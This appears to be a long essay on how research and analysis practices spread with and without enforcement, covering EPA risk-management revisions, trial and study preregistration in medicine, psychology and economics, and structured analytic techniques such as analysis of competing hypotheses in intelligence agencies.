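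The Chemical Safety Board told the EPA in May that the agency's proposed chemical safety revisions were "a significant step backward", Safety+Health reports in *EPA's proposed chemical safety revisions would 'hinder' good practices, safety board says*. The White House wants to close the board, but Congress has repeatedly refused. The board has a budget of around $14 million and fewer than 50 staff, according to Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*.

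The EPA received about 31,000 comments and planned to issue a final rule in late 2026. In August the law firm Spencer Fane advised companies to keep following the existing rules until then. Under one of the less noticed changes, companies would no longer have to record why they declined a hazard team's recommendations, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). Plants under OSHA's standard would still have to document how they resolved each recommendation. At other plants, an inspector could find a complete hazard study on file and be unable to tell why the company had declined its recommendations.

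## Registering studies in advance in medicine, psychology and economics

Researchers who preregister a study file their plan before they see the data, so readers can later compare the paper with the plan. An inspector can use an old hazard study in a similar way, to check whether the company fitted the valve that the study team asked for. For most of the twentieth century, readers of medical trials could not make this kind of check, because researchers seldom published their plans. If a paper reported that a drug improved sleep, nobody outside the team knew whether sleep was what the researchers had set out to measure.

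Leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005. Psychologists mostly relied on persuasion, and economists combined persuasion with requirements. The three fields therefore allow a rough comparison of how a method spreads with and without a penalty for not using it.

### Five outcomes and a useless drug

Suppose a company tests a drug that does nothing. Its researchers compare treated and untreated patients on five outcomes: pain, sleep, appetite, mood and blood pressure. By convention, they call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Each test therefore has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the five outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

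1 − 0.95⁵ = 1 − 0.774 = 0.226, or about 23%.

If researchers can choose a trial's main outcome after seeing the results, they can publish one that came out positive by chance and present it as the purpose of the trial. Out of 1,000 useless drugs, about 226 would be reported in a paper as having an effect. The number would fall to 50 if every team had to name its main outcome in advance and was judged on that alone. The tests would be no more accurate than before, but researchers could no longer choose which one to count.

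Real outcomes tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure is somewhat lower than 23%. A team could also keep all five outcomes and test each at a stricter threshold of 1%, which brings the overall risk back to about 5%. But readers can trust that correction only if they know the team measured five outcomes and not fifteen.

Researchers make many other choices. In 2011 Joseph Simmons, a psychologist who later worked on the algorithm-aversion experiments, and two colleagues simulated experiments in which there was no real effect. The simulated researcher could choose between two outcomes, add participants after a disappointing result, adjust for gender, and drop one of three experimental conditions. When all four options were available, 61% of the experiments gave a significant result. Each choice is easy to defend on its own, so an honest researcher can make all of them without feeling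 that anything is wrong. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) cites survey evidence that psychologists made such choices in their routine work.

A public registry also reveals studies that were never published. If ten teams each test the useless drug on a single outcome, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them gets a significant result. If only that team publishes, the drug looks effective. With a list of all ten trials, readers would at least know that nine were missing.

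### Two decades without a penalty

The cancer researcher John Simes proposed an international registry of trials in 1986. He had found that, for advanced ovarian cancer, a combination of drugs looked significantly better than a single drug in published trials, but not in trials registered beforehand. This was direct evidence that doctors were reading a biased selection of trials, but it changed very little. The idea took two decades to become reality, according to *Trial registration 10 years on* (Weber, Merino and Loder, 2015).

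In 1997, Congress ordered a public registry of trials testing drugs for serious illnesses. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but the law set no penalty for companies that ignored it.

In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of publishing one favourable study of the antidepressant paroxetine in children and teenagers while holding back others that found no benefit or pointed to a risk of suicidal behaviour. GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing, but within three months it paid $2.5 million to settle and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. Simes had argued from statistics that doctors might not be seeing all the evidence, and the lawsuit gave the public a specific allegation about a drug given to children.

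The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, announced a registration rule in September 2004. Its journals would not consider a trial that began after 1 July 2005 unless the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register.

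Researchers and companies did not welcome the rule. In *Clinical trial registration*, the editors' own review of it, Laine, Horton and colleagues (2007) recall "much angst" among people who feared that registration would be a burden and stifle competition. The second fear was reasonable, since rivals can see from an entry what a company is testing years before the results are out.

They still registered their trials, and the number on ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73%, from 13,153 on 20 May 2005 to 22,714 on 11 October. Part of the rise was a backlog, because trials that had been running for years had to register by the September deadline. But by April 2007 the registry held more than 40,000 trials and was gaining over 200 a week. The editors wrote that registration had been the exception three years earlier and was now the rule.

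The committee had only 12 member journals, but its requirement also influenced trials that those journals never published. Researchers have to register before the first patient enrols, long before they know which journal will take the paper, so anyone who hopes to publish in *The Lancet* must register even if the trial ends up somewhere else. A researcher who doesn't register in time can't correct the omission later. Scores of other journals then adopted the rule too.

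### Blank fields and late entries

In the summer of the deadline, drug companies and other industry sponsors registered 2,670 studies. The main outcome was blank in 24% of those records and vague in many others. Researchers who register a trial without stating its main outcome are as free to choose one afterwards as if they had never registered. Four companies had evaded the rules more crudely, by entering names too general to identify the treatment. Publicity helped reduce the share of industry records with this fault from 10% in May to 2% in October.

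The journals did not enforce their own rule strictly. Huić, Marušić and Marušić (2011), in *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, checked 152 trials that the committee's journals published in the first two and a half years. By their figures, at least 17 of the trials registered after both the September deadline and the start of recruitment, which the rule did not allow.

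They found that 59 records, or 39%, had no main outcome in the proper field. In 48 of these the information was elsewhere in the record, so 11 trials, or 7%, named no main outcome anywhere when they first registered. The target number of patients differed between the registry and the published paper in 78% of trials. A team that can stop recruiting whenever the result looks good has another way to produce a false positive, although many trials miss their targets because too few patients volunteer.

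In the same study, 77% of the 31 trials that registered before recruiting, as the editors' rule intended, left at least one field empty, compared with 48% of those that registered late. The trials that registered on time also changed their entries more often. Researchers who register early know less about how the trial will run, so they leave gaps and fill them in afterwards. A deadline therefore gets trials registered on time but does not ensure that their entries are complete.

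### A law that regulators enforced by reminder

Registration shows that a trial exists, but not how it turned out. In 2007 Congress also required companies and researchers to post the results of many trials. According to *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), a guide from the law firm Foley, they generally have one year after they finish collecting data on the main outcome, whatever the findings and whether or not the drug reaches the market.

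The detailed regulations followed only in 2016. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, which runs the Oxford University website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, treats the law as effectively in force for trials due after January 2018. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the law but does not publish a count of overdue trials, so the institute keeps its own.

On 30 March 2026, almost 19 years after Congress passed the law, FDA (2026) wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials whose results appeared to be missing or incomplete, and asked them to comply voluntarily. Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) reports that, by the agency's analysis, no results had been submitted for 29.6% of the trials for which they were required. The maximum fine is $10,000 a day per trial, so fines for 3,000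 trials could in theory reach $30 million a day. A spokesperson quoted in RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* described the messages as "targeted outreach" and said that formal notices and fines might follow.

*FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent the letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October. Two letters are few compared with the 2,200 reminders, and a company can see that it is unlikely to receive one.

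Companies are more likely to complete and publish a particular study when the regulator is waiting for it. RAPS's *Study*, an article from July 2026, describes research on the follow-up studies that the FDA attaches to drug approvals. Companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten such drugs and had published the vast majority of the results. Unlike a university researcher whose trial failed five years ago, those companies have a product on sale and a continuing relationship with the agency.

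The editors' rule was easier to enforce than the law on reporting results. The editors automatically refused publication, which researchers badly wanted, and lost nothing by doing so. The FDA has to find each offender, warn it and then decide whether a fine is worth the effort.

### Fewer successes in large heart trials

The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from Kaplan and Irvin (2015). They examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments and supplements funded by one American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, when the institute's trials were registered in advance, only 2 (8%) did.

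In 12 of the 25 later trials, a heart-related outcome other than the main one showed a significant benefit. Before registration, a team with that result might have presented the other outcome as the main one, as in the calculation about the useless drug.

A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but other things changed besides registration. By 2000 ordinary care for heart patients was much better, so a new treatment had less room to improve on it, and researchers may already have found the treatments with the biggest effects. Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations, such as more industry funding or fewer comparisons with a placebo, and did not find that these accounted for the fall. Because the study covers only one funder and compares trials before and after a single date, nobody can separate the causes completely. That date is also five years before the editors' rule,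 so the rule cannot have caused the change, although the change supports the editors' reasoning.

### Psychologists try persuasion

Psychologists had worried for decades about small samples and selective reporting, but most had carried on as before. *The struggle to make transparency mainstream* (2025) dates their crisis to the early 2010s, when journals published some findings that were hard to believe and a large project then repeated earlier studies and confirmed fewer than 40% of them. These failures triggered change even though no patient had died, no prosecutor had sued anyone, and the embarrassment was mild and spread across many people.

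Much of the push for preregistration in psychology came from junior researchers and methods specialists, who offered their colleagues reasons and rewards for doing it. No committee of psychology editors imposed a general rule. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preregistration Becoming the Norm in Psychological Science* argued that researchers would not preregister merely because it was good practice.

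One reward was the registered report. Psychonomic Society's *Arguments for Preregistering Psychology Research* warns that people confuse this with ordinary preregistration, in which a researcher files a plan but a journal can still reject the finished study. With a registered report, the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone collects the data. A dull result no longer prevents publication, so the researcher has much less reason to look for an exciting one. *Registered Reports*, the introduction to an early special issue, presented 15 of these articles, all replications of well-known experiments, which journals might otherwise have rejected.

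Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of ordinary psychology papers but in only 44% of registered reports. The format does not explain the whole difference, because many of the registered reports were attempts to repeat doubtful findings, and researchers may choose the format when they expect a hypothesis to fail. But a field that tests uncertain hypotheses can't honestly find support for 96% of them.

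From 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* offered a more modest reward, a badge printed on papers whose authors shared their data, shared their materials or preregistered. Giofrè and colleagues, in *The influence of journal submission guidelines on authors' reporting of statistics*, found that the share of its papers with open data rose from 3% in 2013 to 39% in 2015. Preregistration rose by only about two percentage points. Authors can upload their data in an afternoon once a paper is finished, but they must preregister before the study starts, and most studies heading for publication in 2015 had already begun. A follow-up five years later found that preregistration had risen sharply and was much more common there than at a comparison journal without badges. Researchers who favour these practices may also prefer to submit to a journal that rewards them, so the badges were probably only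 partly responsible.

A more practical reward is free data collection, which a German institute offers to researchers who submit a good preregistration (Spitzer, Bosnjak and Mueller, 2024, *Testing the Usability of the Psychological Research Preregistration-Quantitative (PRP-QUANT) Template*).

### How many psychologists do it

In an online survey from late 2021, 62% of psychologists said they had preregistered at least one study. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology*, randomly sampled 200 articles published in psychology journals in 2022 and found an accessible preregistration for 14 of them (7%), up from 2% for 2014 to 2017.

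Both numbers can be right. The survey counts a researcher who preregistered even once in ten years, but that one study adds little to the share of preregistered articles in the sample. Researchers keen on preregistration are also more likely to answer a survey about it, and only about 8% of those the organisers found through article databases responded.

Even the 7% rate overstates how well persuasion worked, because five of the 14 preregistrations were in clinical trial registries, where medicine's rules apply. Without those five, the rate is 4.5%.

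The rate was higher in prominent journals, at 14%. *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which about 43% of the papers in four leading journals for psychology experiments had at least one preregistered study in 2022. Preregistration suits experiments, and most psychology articles do not report an experiment. Psychologists at universities in Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Luxembourg linked 5% of their empirical articles to a preregistration in 2020 and 12% in 2023.

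Researchers in some specialities have hardly begun to preregister their studies. *Identifying the 50 most productive researchers in top-tier, broad-scope educational psychology journals* (2026) found that the most prolific authors in that field had preregistered eight of their studies from 2017 to 2022, or 1.4%. In research on false memories, *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (2026) reported that about three-quarters of studies shared their data by 2023, but only 20% to 25% were preregistered. Both practices are voluntary in that field, and researchers have more often adopted data sharing, which doesn't restrict their choices.

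### What researchers feared and what they met

Washburn and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Some Psychology Researchers Resist Adopting Proposed Reforms to Research Practices?*, asked 1,035 social and personality psychologists whether it was acceptable not to follow four reforms, and why. The respondents had adopted some reforms, such as reporting effect sizes, more than preregistration. From the reasons they gave, Washburn and colleagues concluded that the field needed more discussion and education about whether the reforms were useful and feasible. Grove and Meehl had also blamed poor education for resistance to statistical prediction. People who favour a method naturally draw this conclusion, but some objectors may understand the method well.

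Spitzer and Mueller (2023), in *Registered report: Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration*, asked people who had never preregistered a study what worried them about it, and asked people who had done so what had gone wrong. The answers allow a comparison between the problems people expected and those they experienced. The main analysis included 289 psychologists.

| Difficulty | Feared it (94 who had never preregistered) | Met it (190 who had) |
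|---|---|---|
| It takes a long time | 62% | 45% |
| Too little flexibility | 54% | 15% |
| The study loses credibility if plans change | 45% | 17% |
| Someone steals the idea | 37% | 5% |
| Not knowing what to include | 30% | 41% |

The complaint about time was largely justified. The fears about flexibility, credibility and theft mostly did not come true, and the only difficulty people underestimated was working out what to write. The two columns describe different people, though. Researchers who do mostly exploratory work have good reason to fear inflexibility and to avoid preregistering, so if preregistration were mandatory, the share who run into inflexibility would probably rise above 15%.

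Researchers seem to become more willing to preregister after they have tried it. Among those who had preregistered, 67 said their motivation had since grown and 15 said it had shrunk. The benefit they mentioned most often was better planning, which helps the researcher directly, as well as the reader.

On preregistration, animal researchers are roughly where psychologists were before the replication crisis. *A survey of researchers’ attitudes to preregistration in animal research* (Priboi, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) drew replies from 418 people who direct animal experiments in Switzerland. Only 10% had preregistered a study, and 39% had never heard of preregistration. Respondents raised the familiar objections of bureaucracy (78%), time (71%) and low flexibility (66%). Researchers in Switzerland already have to apply for a licence for every animal experiment, so some made the fair complaint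 that a second form covering much of the same ground was pointless.

*The long horizon of animal study preregistration* (Pellegrini and Toelch, 2026), a commentary on that survey, attributes some of the resistance to misconceptions. For example, researchers can keep a registration private until they publish, and its timestamp can prove who had an idea first. The commentary also reports that nearly half of the respondents said a policy requirement would influence them, while almost a third said nothing would. People do not always predict this well about themselves, and medical researchers in 2004 might also have said that nothing would influence them.

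### Economists who register against their own opinion

Economists took a middle course. The American Economic Association opened a registry for randomised trials in 2013. From January 2018 its journals required registration for field experiments, which are carried out in real settings such as schools or villages, but not for laboratory or online experiments.

Imai and colleagues searched 19 leading journals and found seven papers with a preregistered experiment in 2017. For 2023 they give two different counts, 179 and 190. They also surveyed 519 researchers, mostly members of a society for experimental economists. Two-thirds viewed preregistration favourably, and 86% had done it at least once. They warn that their respondents may be keener on preregistration than the profession as a whole.

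More than 80% of respondents with a very unfavourable view of preregistration had done it anyway. Three-quarters of those who were not in favour gave journals' requirements or recommendations as a reason, and nearly half wanted to signal that their work was credible. Economists who favoured the practice named credibility most often (84%), ahead of contributing to open research (73%). Few in either group expected it to improve their own studies much. Researchers may therefore use a method without being convinced that it works, provided that editors and colleagues appear to be convinced.

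Preregistration rose steeply at several journals that had no policy on it, including the *Journal of Public Economics* and the *Journal of Development Economics*, because economists who hope to publish in the *American Economic Review* have to plan for its rule. If their paper is rejected there, it is already registered when they submit it elsewhere. The medical editors' rule had spread in the same way.

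But the association's rule has a large loophole, because researchers may register a trial at any stage, even after it is over. Imai and colleagues cite a study of papers from 2018 to 2021 in which only 35% of the statistical results in the association's journals came from trials registered before they ended. Registering a finished trial still adds it to the public list, but it can't limit the researcher's choices, so for that purpose registration has been adopted only on paper. Fewer than a quarter of the 519 respondents wanted their own society to make preregistration compulsory, although more than three-quarters wanted guidelines.

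### The critics' case

The psychologist Richard Shiffrin holds that most scientific progress comes from results nobody expected. On this view, a scientist who has promised to look for only one thing may miss a more interesting one. *Don't Interfere with my Art* quotes and disputes this argument. Many of the economists whom Imai and colleagues surveyed shared some of Shiffrin's worry, expecting preregistration to make research less creative and less risky.

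The usual reply is that researchers may still explore the data as much as they like, so long as they label the result as exploration and then test it on new data. In *Open Science Is Liberating and Can Foster Creativity*, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2018) go further and argue that scientists explore more comfortably when they don't have to pretend they planned it all. The reply is logically sound, but it assumes that journals and colleagues will value work labelled as exploration, and 7% of Spitzer and Mueller's respondents listed the devaluing of such work as a drawback of preregistration.

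A deeper criticism is that preregistration does nothing for theory. If a psychologist predicts that people tip more in a blue room, preregisters the study and turns out to be right, preregistration makes the result more trustworthy, but nobody knows why blue should matter or whether green would work as well. The critics are right about this. That is a reason not to expect too much of preregistration, but hardly a reason to avoid it, since a theorist would want to know that the effect exists before trying to explain it.

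The most damaging objection is that a plan often leaves researchers nearly as free as before. If the plan names the outcome but not the rule for excluding unusual participants, and there are five reasonable rules, the researcher again has five chances, although the risk of a false positive will be below 23% because the results will be similar. Such gaps are common. Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Sectional Study of the Completeness of Preregistrations by Psychological Authors*, checked preregistrations for six elements, including the hypothesis, the sample size, the exclusion rules and a time stamp, and found all six in only about half of them. Plans for articles in more prestigious journals were no more complete. Imai and colleagues cite a study of 195 plans in economics and political science, nearly half of which lacked at least one key element.

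Researchers also depart from the plans they do write. Of 27 preregistered studies from *Psychological Science*, again cited by Imai and colleagues, 89% deviated at least once, most often on sample size, exclusions or analysis. Deviations can be reasonable, since equipment breaks and reviewers ask for changes, and 83% of the economists thought them acceptable if researchers explain them. But researchers often don't mention them, so a reader who sees the word "preregistered" assumes they followed their plan when they did not.

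Reformers have also had lapses in preregistration. *Why I continue to support the science reform movement despite its flaws* (2023), a blog post by one of them, relays the complaint that prominent colleagues published a paper promoting preregistration without following preregistered analysis plans. The journal retracted that paper in 2024. Priboi and colleagues registered their survey plan on 25 June 2024, one day before the survey closed, and to their credit they disclosed this.

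In *You must tug that thread*, Morey fears that preregistration could become a "trusted gold standard" and lead researchers to accept a poor analysis because they had planned it. Some evidence supports this. On a scale from 0 to 10, the economists rated the credibility of a significant result at 8.6 if the test was preregistered and 7.0 if it was not. Yet according to research that Imai and colleagues cite, economics papers show less sign of researchers trying analyses until one works if the study was registered with a detailed plan, but not if it was registered without one. Readers who give a preregistered result more credence without reading the registration may therefore be trusting it too much.

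Defenders answer that an imperfect plan is still better than none, because a reader can compare it with the paper and see what changed. All that researchers now know about undisclosed deviations in preregistered studies comes from such comparisons, and without a plan they could not have detected the same changes.

### Uptake with and without a publication rule

| Field | What a researcher risks by not registering | Uptake |
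|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Leading journals refuse the trial (from 2005) | Registered trials rose 73% in under five months |
| Economics | Some leading journals refuse field experiments (from 2018) | 13% of randomised trials in 15 journals in 2018, 40% in 2021 |
| Psychology | Usually nothing | 2% of articles in 2014–2017, 7% in 2022 |
| Animal research | Usually nothing | About 550 registered studies worldwide by 2025 |

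Because the measures differ, the table can't show how many times faster one field adopted registration than another, but the order of the fields is hard to explain without the publication rules. Psychologists had the most public crisis, free registries, badges and a decade of advocacy, yet they adopted registration more slowly than economists, whose main addition was that a few journals required it for publication. Trials may also suit preregistration better than most psychology does, which could account for some of the gap, but they suited it equally well between 1986 and 2004, when few researchers registered them.

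The evidence that compulsion lowers the quality of preregistration is thin, though 12% of those who answered Spitzer and Mueller's question about a mandate feared that people would preregister badly if forced to. Medical entries were often vague, but about half of psychologists' plans are also incomplete, and psychologists who preregister mostly do so by choice. Volunteers should be especially conscientious, so the gaps in their plans suggest that quality depends more on whether anyone reads a plan than on why it was written.

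Few people compare a paper with its registered plan. Imai and colleagues cite a survey in which 34% of reviewers and editors at medical journals checked the registration, eight years after the editors' rule. Among psychologists, 29% told Spitzer and Mueller that they always or usually read the preregistration that goes with a paper. Economists who review papers claim to be more diligent, and 70% of those who had handled a preregistered study said they had looked at the plan at least some of the time. When Imai and colleagues asked economists how often they expected a reviewer to look, the median answer was 31%. Comparing a plan with a paper by hand is slow, and *RegCheck* (2026) describes a software tool that does it. Most of the journals in the economists' sample have not told authors how to report a deviation from the plan, and respondents disagreed about whether the reviewers, the editor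 or somebody appointed for the purpose should check.

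## Structured analytic techniques in intelligence agencies

Most psychologists did not preregister their studies, despite plenty of evidence that loose analysis was producing false results. In contrast, a 2004 law required American intelligence agencies to challenge their own conclusions more systematically, although hardly anyone had tested whether the available methods made analysts more accurate.

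Those methods were the structured analytic techniques (SATs), which make analysts put their reasoning in writing. Until then, most analysts had relied on knowing the country or weapon they studied well and thinking hard about it. But someone who already believes a country is building a bomb can usually find reports that fit that belief, a problem psychologists call confirmation bias.

### Tanks at a border

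Richards Heuer of the CIA developed the best-known technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Suppose satellite pictures show that a country has moved tanks to its neighbour's border. An analyst thinks of three explanations: the country is about to invade, it is holding an exercise, or it is bluffing to win concessions. She puts the explanations in columns and the evidence in rows, and rates how consistent each item is with each explanation, from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent).

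| Evidence | Invasion | Exercise | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks have moved to the border | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Field hospitals have received fresh blood | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| The army has called up reservists for only two weeks | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| The government has demanded a border province | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| **Total of the negative ratings** | **−2** | **−3** | **−1** |

The analyst works across the rows, so she has to compare all three explanations against each piece of evidence and cannot build a case for just one. The tanks are her most dramatic evidence, but she can cross them out because they fit every explanation equally well and don't help her choose. She then adds up only the negative ratings and ranks a bluff as most likely because it has the least evidence against it. If she had added up all the ratings, invasion would have come first with 4 points, ahead of bluff with 3 and exercise with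 1.

She also checks whether the ranking depends on a single doubtful item, and here it does. If the report about the reservists is false, nothing counts against an invasion, and invasion ranks first. Finally, she lists what to watch for next.

The rule is to count only inconsistencies, because supporting evidence is easy to find. Someone who expects an invasion can collect 20 reports of tanks, all of which would also fit an exercise, whereas one fact that contradicts an explanation may rule it out. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, suspect that this rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas about science. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but analysts rarely test universal claims. The blood in the field hospitals makes an exercise unlikely but not impossible. If evidence only shifts the odds, supporting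 evidence shifts them too, and an analyst who ignores it loses information. The matrix also leaves out how often such build-ups have led to war.

Other techniques are simpler. In a key assumptions check, analysts list their assumptions, such as that the country's leader controls the army, and ask what supports each one and what would follow if it were wrong. In devil's advocacy, one person argues against the consensus, but everybody knows the advocate is playing a part. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, cited studies in which devil's advocacy did not necessarily make people reconsider and sometimes left them more confident in their original view.

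### The law arrives before the evidence

Heuer's interest in alternative explanations grew out of the case of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected to the United States in 1964. Some CIA officers decided he was a Soviet plant and read a string of suspicious events as proof. The agency locked him up for about three years, and Heuer concluded that it had made too little effort to find other explanations for those events.

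The CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collected articles that Heuer had written between 1978 and 1986. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* called the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process". But the earliest controlled test of structured hypothesis testing that Artner and colleagues list did not appear until 2000. According to Mandel and colleagues, the techniques remained largely optional tricks of the trade in the 1990s, so analysts satisfied with their own judgement could ignore them.

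The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 changed this. Before the invasion, American agencies had reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but inspectors later found no stockpiles or active nuclear programme. In July 2004 a Senate committee blamed a shared presumption that the weapons existed, which it found so strong that the agencies had not used their existing mechanisms for challenging assumptions. Because the techniques were optional, analysts had not used them when they were most needed.

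Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act that December. It required the new Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies carried out "alternative analysis" of their conclusions, as appropriate, but did not prescribe ACH or any other technique. Researchers therefore overstate the act slightly when they describe it, as they often do, as making SATs compulsory. The director's analytic standards, issued in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203, repeated the requirement to consider alternatives. Training then spread quickly. The Defense Intelligence Agency based its introductory courses for analysts on the techniques, according to the agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008). Britain made similar reforms after its own inquiry into the Iraq intelligence.

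At the time of the law, the evidence for structured hypothesis testing consisted mainly of two small studies. One, published by a military intelligence college in 2000, found that the method markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) appeared two months before the law and tested 24 people. It found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias among people with no intelligence background but not among those with one, partly because the experienced people were less biased to begin with. Neither result would have justified a national requirement. The agencies acted because of the failures, and the techniques were an obvious response to the inquiries' criticisms.

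Heuer noted in 2009 that no part of the intelligence community had the authority or the money to test structured analytic techniques systematically. The following year, members of a professional association suggested testing Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Heuer replied that he would be inclined to ignore any experiment that did not copy exactly how agencies used the method and "stick with my common sense judgment", although he had spent much of his career warning analysts against relying on theirs.

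### One analyst in three

About ten years after the law, Stephen Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency for his doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. One in three said they never used the techniques. The analysts were reporting their own use, so the true share may have been higher.

Analysts trained in the techniques were more likely to use them (the strength of the relationship was 0.41 out of a possible 1). Analysts who thought the techniques valuable were also somewhat more likely to use them (0.23). Time pressure made no significant difference.

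The finding on time pressure is surprising because almost all the managers and specialists in analytic methods interviewed by Artner and colleagues said that many analysts considered the techniques too slow. Analysts may give lack of time as a polite reason for skipping something they don't value. Or nearly everyone at the agency may have been short of time, in which case time pressure could not explain why only some analysts used the techniques. A survey of 80 people also has a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.3 or stronger, so it may have missed a weaker effect. The training result should also be treated with caution, because analysts who already like the techniques may be the ones who sign up for courses.

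Analysts and outside critics also objected that the techniques left no room for expert intuition, could not keep up with fast-moving events and could not handle all the variables in a complex problem. One critic of ACH pointed out that it requires an enormous number of small judgements, many based on assumptions that the analyst never writes down. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) gave the objectors some support, stating that the world is too complex for any single approach to suit every problem. Advocates replied that using a technique early saves time later, when colleagues review and edit the paper.

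A later, smaller survey covered a fusion centre, an office where American federal, state and local agencies pool information. Coulthart, one of the survey's authors, summed up the analysts' view of the techniques as "useful...just not for them".

No agency routinely recorded how often analysts used the techniques, so Artner and colleagues looked for signs of them in finished reports. They found them in 18 of 63 (29%): 6 of 29 long CIA assessments, 4 of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council (which writes for all the agencies together), and 8 of 20 other CIA and DIA papers. Some analysts may have used a technique early on without mentioning it, though almost all the CIA assessments included a note on their methods. On the other hand, the sample favoured long papers and the CIA, where use was probably highest. The most common technique was describing several alternative futures, and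 none of the 18 papers openly used ACH.

The papers that used a technique covered a wider range of outcomes, while most of the others assumed that present trends would continue. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a paper that describes four possible futures is bound to cover more outcomes than a paper that describes one. The reviewers did not check which papers turned out to be right, and they thought some papers that used no technique were outstanding. They presented their work as a pilot for a much larger study, but Artner said in a 2022 interview that the intelligence community had not funded a continuation.

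### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The most detailed test of ACH took place at a British intelligence organisation. Mandel and colleagues reported part of the results, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) reported the rest in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. The researchers randomly divided 50 analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average, into two groups. One group took a half-day course in ACH and then had to use it. The other took the course only after the experiment.

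Each analyst had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts also had 12 facts about the man, such as which languages he spoke and whether he had a job, and knew how common each was in every tribe. The right answer was the Conda, the second-largest tribe, with a probability of 46%.

| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
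|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% of the 16 who could be checked |

Random numbers would have been off by 33 points on average, so both groups did only slightly better than chance. The differences in accuracy between the groups were small enough to be due to luck. The experiment therefore does not show that ACH makes analysts less accurate, but it also gives no sign that ACH makes them more accurate.

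The trained analysts were much better at judging which facts were informative, as supporters of ACH would expect. This did not help them find the answer, perhaps because so few of them considered the size of each tribe. An analyst who weighed all 12 facts perfectly but ignored the sizes would have chosen the Acanda, the smallest tribe.

Most of the trained analysts did not follow the method. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, while 19 counted evidence for and against each tribe, much as the untrained analysts did. Those 19 may have been right, since relying only on inconsistent evidence discards useful information. But because so few followed the method, the experiment tested a half-day course in ACH more than faithful use of ACH. The result still matters to agencies that pay for such courses. Dhami and colleagues point out that a British military handbook also departs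 from the method, by telling analysts to add up scores for how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis.

A fair objection to the experiment is that the task was too simple. The analysts received a complete list of hypotheses and knew that the man was telling the truth, whereas a real analyst has to think of the hypotheses and may be the target of deception. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that does not help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a harder one. This does not quite follow, because ACH might be most useful for the parts of the job that the experiment left out.

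Another British experiment partly addressed this objection by adapting real intelligence about Iraq's weapons. It tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British agencies, and found no significant effect on confirmation bias or on the tendency to be swayed by the order of the evidence. However, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. A later review of six experiments concluded that ACH had little or no overall benefit and might do harm, and advised agencies not to make it compulsory. The review was not fully independent of the earlier research, because one of its two authors had also worked on the tribe experiment.

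Coulthart's dissertation was more favourable. It drew on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Mandel and colleagues reject this conclusion about ACH because the studies of it were small and hardly ever measured accuracy. Some of Coulthart's findings also weaken the case for ACH and brainstorming. Weighing the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for contradictions, the main idea behind ACH, and people were less creative when they worked face to face, as they do in most brainstorming sessions.

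In 2018 Welton Chang, Mandel and two colleagues suggested reasons the techniques might fail. One is that trainers warn everyone against the same bias without checking which way each person errs. If analysts are already too cautious, a warning against overconfidence will make their judgments worse, and Mandel's earlier research had found that intelligence forecasts were underconfident.

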